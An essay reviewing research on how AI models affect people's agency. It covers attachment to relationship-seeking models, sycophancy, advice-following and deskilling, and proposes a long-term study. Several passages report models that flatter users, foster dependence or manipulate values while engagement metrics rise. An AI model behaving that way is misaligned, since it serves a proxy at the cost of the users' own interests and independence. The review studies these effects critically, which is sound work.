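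*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports trials with 3,534 people, in which researchers adjusted how strongly a model sought a relationship with its user. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking models less and less, but became more attached and more inclined to seek AI companionship. Their psychological and social health did not noticeably benefit. This looks like a proxy failure, because a company that counted return visits as a sign of value would see visits rise while enjoyment fell. However, an intention to return does not show what people would think of their attachment on reflection, and some might defend it.

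*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises a four-week trial in which Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of the conditions they assigned. The people who chose to use the chatbot most were lonelier and more dependent on it, but it is unclear whether heavy use contributed to this or loneliness led them to use it more.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of discussions among ChatGPT users, reports that many found flattery irritating rather than harmful. About 1.4 per cent of the discussion was about something like addiction. These complaints point to proxy failure, but users who are happily dependent have little reason to post about it.

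### Assistants that know more about their users

An interest-tracking system would have to know its user well. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested whether people become more dependent on an assistant that knows about them. They had 992 people ask an assistant for relationship advice on five consecutive days. For one group, the assistant remembered their earlier conversations. For another, it had a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire. For the control group, it had no information about them.

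The personal information had no significant effect on how close people felt to the assistant or how much they regretted what they had shared and decided. It also did not lead them to accept impossible suggestions more often in a task about new uses for a household object. People in all three groups felt closer to the assistant as the days passed. By the end, they were more comfortable asking it for advice than asking friends or experts. People whose assistant had no questionnaire to use had also become less comfortable asking other people.

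The lack of extra regret is weak evidence, because Akbulut and colleagues asked about it at the end of the fifth day, when most people would have had little time to see how the advice worked out. The fall in comfort with human advice is hard to interpret, because the questions about regret did not cover it and, without a comparison group that used no AI, the researchers could not be sure that the AI caused it.

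*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a UK AI Security Institute trial with 2,302 people. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75 per cent said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked two weeks later, and the rate was still 60 per cent for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations. The advice did not improve people's well-being. Taking advice is not in itself a loss of agency, so this result does not show a failure. But a company that treated advice-taking as proof of benefit would be using a poor proxy.

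### Skill without the assistant

Tests of skill come closer to measuring agency because they show what people can do alone, but losing a skill may not matter. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. It argues that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see their situation accurately, judge what matters to them or act on their values.

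The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel and software can point out possible ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues that compared procedures doctors did without the software in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed doctors in Norway who worked without the software, then with it, then without it again.

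In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran much shorter experiments online. Some people practised fractions with GPT-5, which had the answers, and others practised alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

All the figures in this table are for work without AI.

| Who did the work | What the figure measures | No AI beforehand | After using AI |
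|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced Polish doctors | Procedures that found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced Norwegian doctors | Procedures that found a growth of at least 5 mm | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced Norwegian doctors | Procedures that found a growth of at least 5 mm | 31.9% | 36.3% |
| 305 Americans, first experiment | Fraction problems solved | 74% | 57% |
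| 585 Americans, second experiment | Fraction problems solved | 77% | 71% |

The Polish doctors' detection rate fell by about a fifth, but nobody assigned the software at random, so differences in patients or the time of year might explain the fall. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group after they took the software away, but this does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the margin of error includes both a fall to about 23 per cent and a rise to about 31 per cent. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures each in the last phase.

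Whether the Polish result is a proxy failure depends on whether the doctors would object to it. A doctor who learned that she now missed more growths without the software would probably object. In that case, the clinic had relied on her performance with the software and overlooked her ability to work without it. If the software were always available, she might reasonably accept the loss. The review doesn't mention anyone asking the doctors, so the question is undecided.

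Liu and colleagues' first experiment probably exaggerated the gap. It excluded people who solved too few practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. The second experiment instead excluded people based on a test taken beforehand, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. People who had used AI still skipped more of the final problems (10 per cent against 7), but this difference was no longer statistically significant.

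How people used the AI seemed to matter in the second experiment. Of those with AI, 61 per cent said they mainly used it to get answers, and this group later solved 65 per cent of the problems alone. Those who mainly asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people who had practised without AI. Both groups had started at about the same level, but they chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may just have been keener to learn.

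These results do not settle the question either. Liu and colleagues paid participants the same amount regardless of their scores, and someone who did not want to get better at fractions could reasonably take the assistant's answers and still approve of that choice afterwards.

Proxy failure is more plausible when people are trying to learn. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes an experiment in which Shen and Tamkin gave AI to a random subset of 52 software developers for a learning task. Those with AI did not finish significantly faster and scored 17 per cent lower on a later test without it, so it is hard to see what benefit they could endorse on reflection. Liu and colleagues cite a similar finding by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which secondary school pupils who practised maths with GPT-4 did worse afterwards without it. A version designed to act as a tutor reduced the harm.

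There is less evidence that assistance makes people more capable on their own. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found growths in more procedures while they had the software (39.5 per cent), and Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last. The detection rate was still above its starting point after the software was removed, but the difference disappeared once they adjusted for which doctors had done the procedures. Hints and tutoring seem to do less damage than answers, but none of these experiments showed that people became better at working alone than they would have been without AI.

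### What the studies leave out

Nobody has shown that any of these assistants tracks the interests its users endorse. In some experiments, researchers deliberately made the AI flatter people or supply answers. When one of these assistants does harm, it is easy to find something its objective left out, so proxy failure will explain most of the results. The results give little indication of what would happen with a system with a much better objective.

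*HumanAgencyBench* avoids some of these difficulties by testing assistants directly. Language models write the users' questions and grade the answers on six behaviours that support agency. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, so an assistant can support agency in one way while threatening it in another. No real person gains or loses agency in the test, so it cannot distinguish the two kinds of failure. If developers trained models to score well on it, the score would become another proxy.

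Most of the experiments were also short. They ranged from about 15 minutes to four weeks, whereas people's standards might take years to change. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the effects they found could grow or level off. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that companies' usage records show what people do with AI but not what they could do without it. Experiments can test this, but only in narrower groups. Fan claims only that present methods cannot show whether AI has eroded skill across the population.

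Few of the studies asked people to judge again later. Anthropic's researchers could detect regret only if a user expressed it in the same conversation, so their figures would not include someone who regretted a message a month later or came to be glad of it.

Questionnaires and skill tests also don't measure domination. To detect it, researchers would have to check who can alter each assistant and whether its users could really stop using it.

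### A study that could decide

Fan proposes linking people's AI usage records, with their consent, to tests of what they can do without the AI. Researchers would vary whether the AI supplied answers, hints, feedback or evaluation. This would be a good way to measure lost skill. To tell a distinct failure from a proxy failure, researchers would also need an assistant that tries to track the interests its users endorse, and an informed judgement from those users after some time away from it.

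The study could recruit people who do not yet use AI to manage their money, deal with officials or write difficult personal messages. It would assign them at random to one of four groups for two years:

- no AI for these tasks
- an ordinary assistant trained on users' immediate approval
- an interest-tracking assistant, which reviews the whole arrangement with the user every three months, including what she can no longer do alone, and follows her considered answer
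- the same interest-tracking assistant with a fixed rule that she must do some of each kind of task herself, even if she would rather not

At the start, each person would write down which decisions she wanted to keep making herself and how much skill she would accept losing. Every six months, she would draw up a budget, contest a bill and write a difficult letter without help. She would also list her options in a realistic dilemma, because someone can keep her skills and still stop thinking of alternatives.

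After two years, everyone would go without AI for these tasks for two months. Each user would then see her test results, the results of the other groups, and a record of what she had handed over to the assistant and how it might have influenced her. She would judge the arrangement as a whole and decide whether to have the assistant back, and the researchers would carry out her decision. They would ask her again a year later. People in the group without AI would judge the same records with the names removed.

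The interest-tracking assistant would also have to predict, before the two months began, what each user would conclude. Poor predictions would mean it was following a proxy, so any harm would be unsurprising. If it predicted accurately and acted on those predictions, any loss of agency would be much less likely to come from a mistake about the user's endorsed interests.

For users of that assistant without the fixed rule, the results might be read as follows.

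| Her agency compared with people who had no AI | Her informed judgement after time away | Judgement of people who had no AI | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lower | Either | Either | No loss to explain |
| Lower | She rejects the arrangement | Either | Proxy failure |
| Lower | She accepts it | They accept it | Probably a fair bargain, if she can still reverse it |
| Lower | She accepts it | They reject it, as she would have at the start | Candidate for a distinct failure |

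The last result would show that disagreement over whose judgement should count arises in practice, though it would not settle the disagreement. The group with the fixed rule would help to test the remedy. If the rule preserved people's agency and better tracking did not, critics would have evidence that serving the interests people endorse is not enough.

The effects measured so far suggest how large the study would need to be. The fall in social satisfaction and the gap in the second fractions experiment were each about 0.2 standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, the number of people needed in each group is

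n ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With d = 0.2, each group needs about 400 people. If a third dropped out, the researchers would have to recruit about 600 for each group, or 2,400 in all.

It would be hard to keep a quarter of them away from AI for two years as banks and phone companies build it into their services, and people willing to try might be unusual. Two years may also be too short for someone's standards to change much. A cheaper first step would be to extend a study like Ibrahim and colleagues'. After people had spent three weeks with a flattering assistant, researchers could tell them how the assistant had affected their group's satisfaction with other people, then ask a month later whether they would choose it again.
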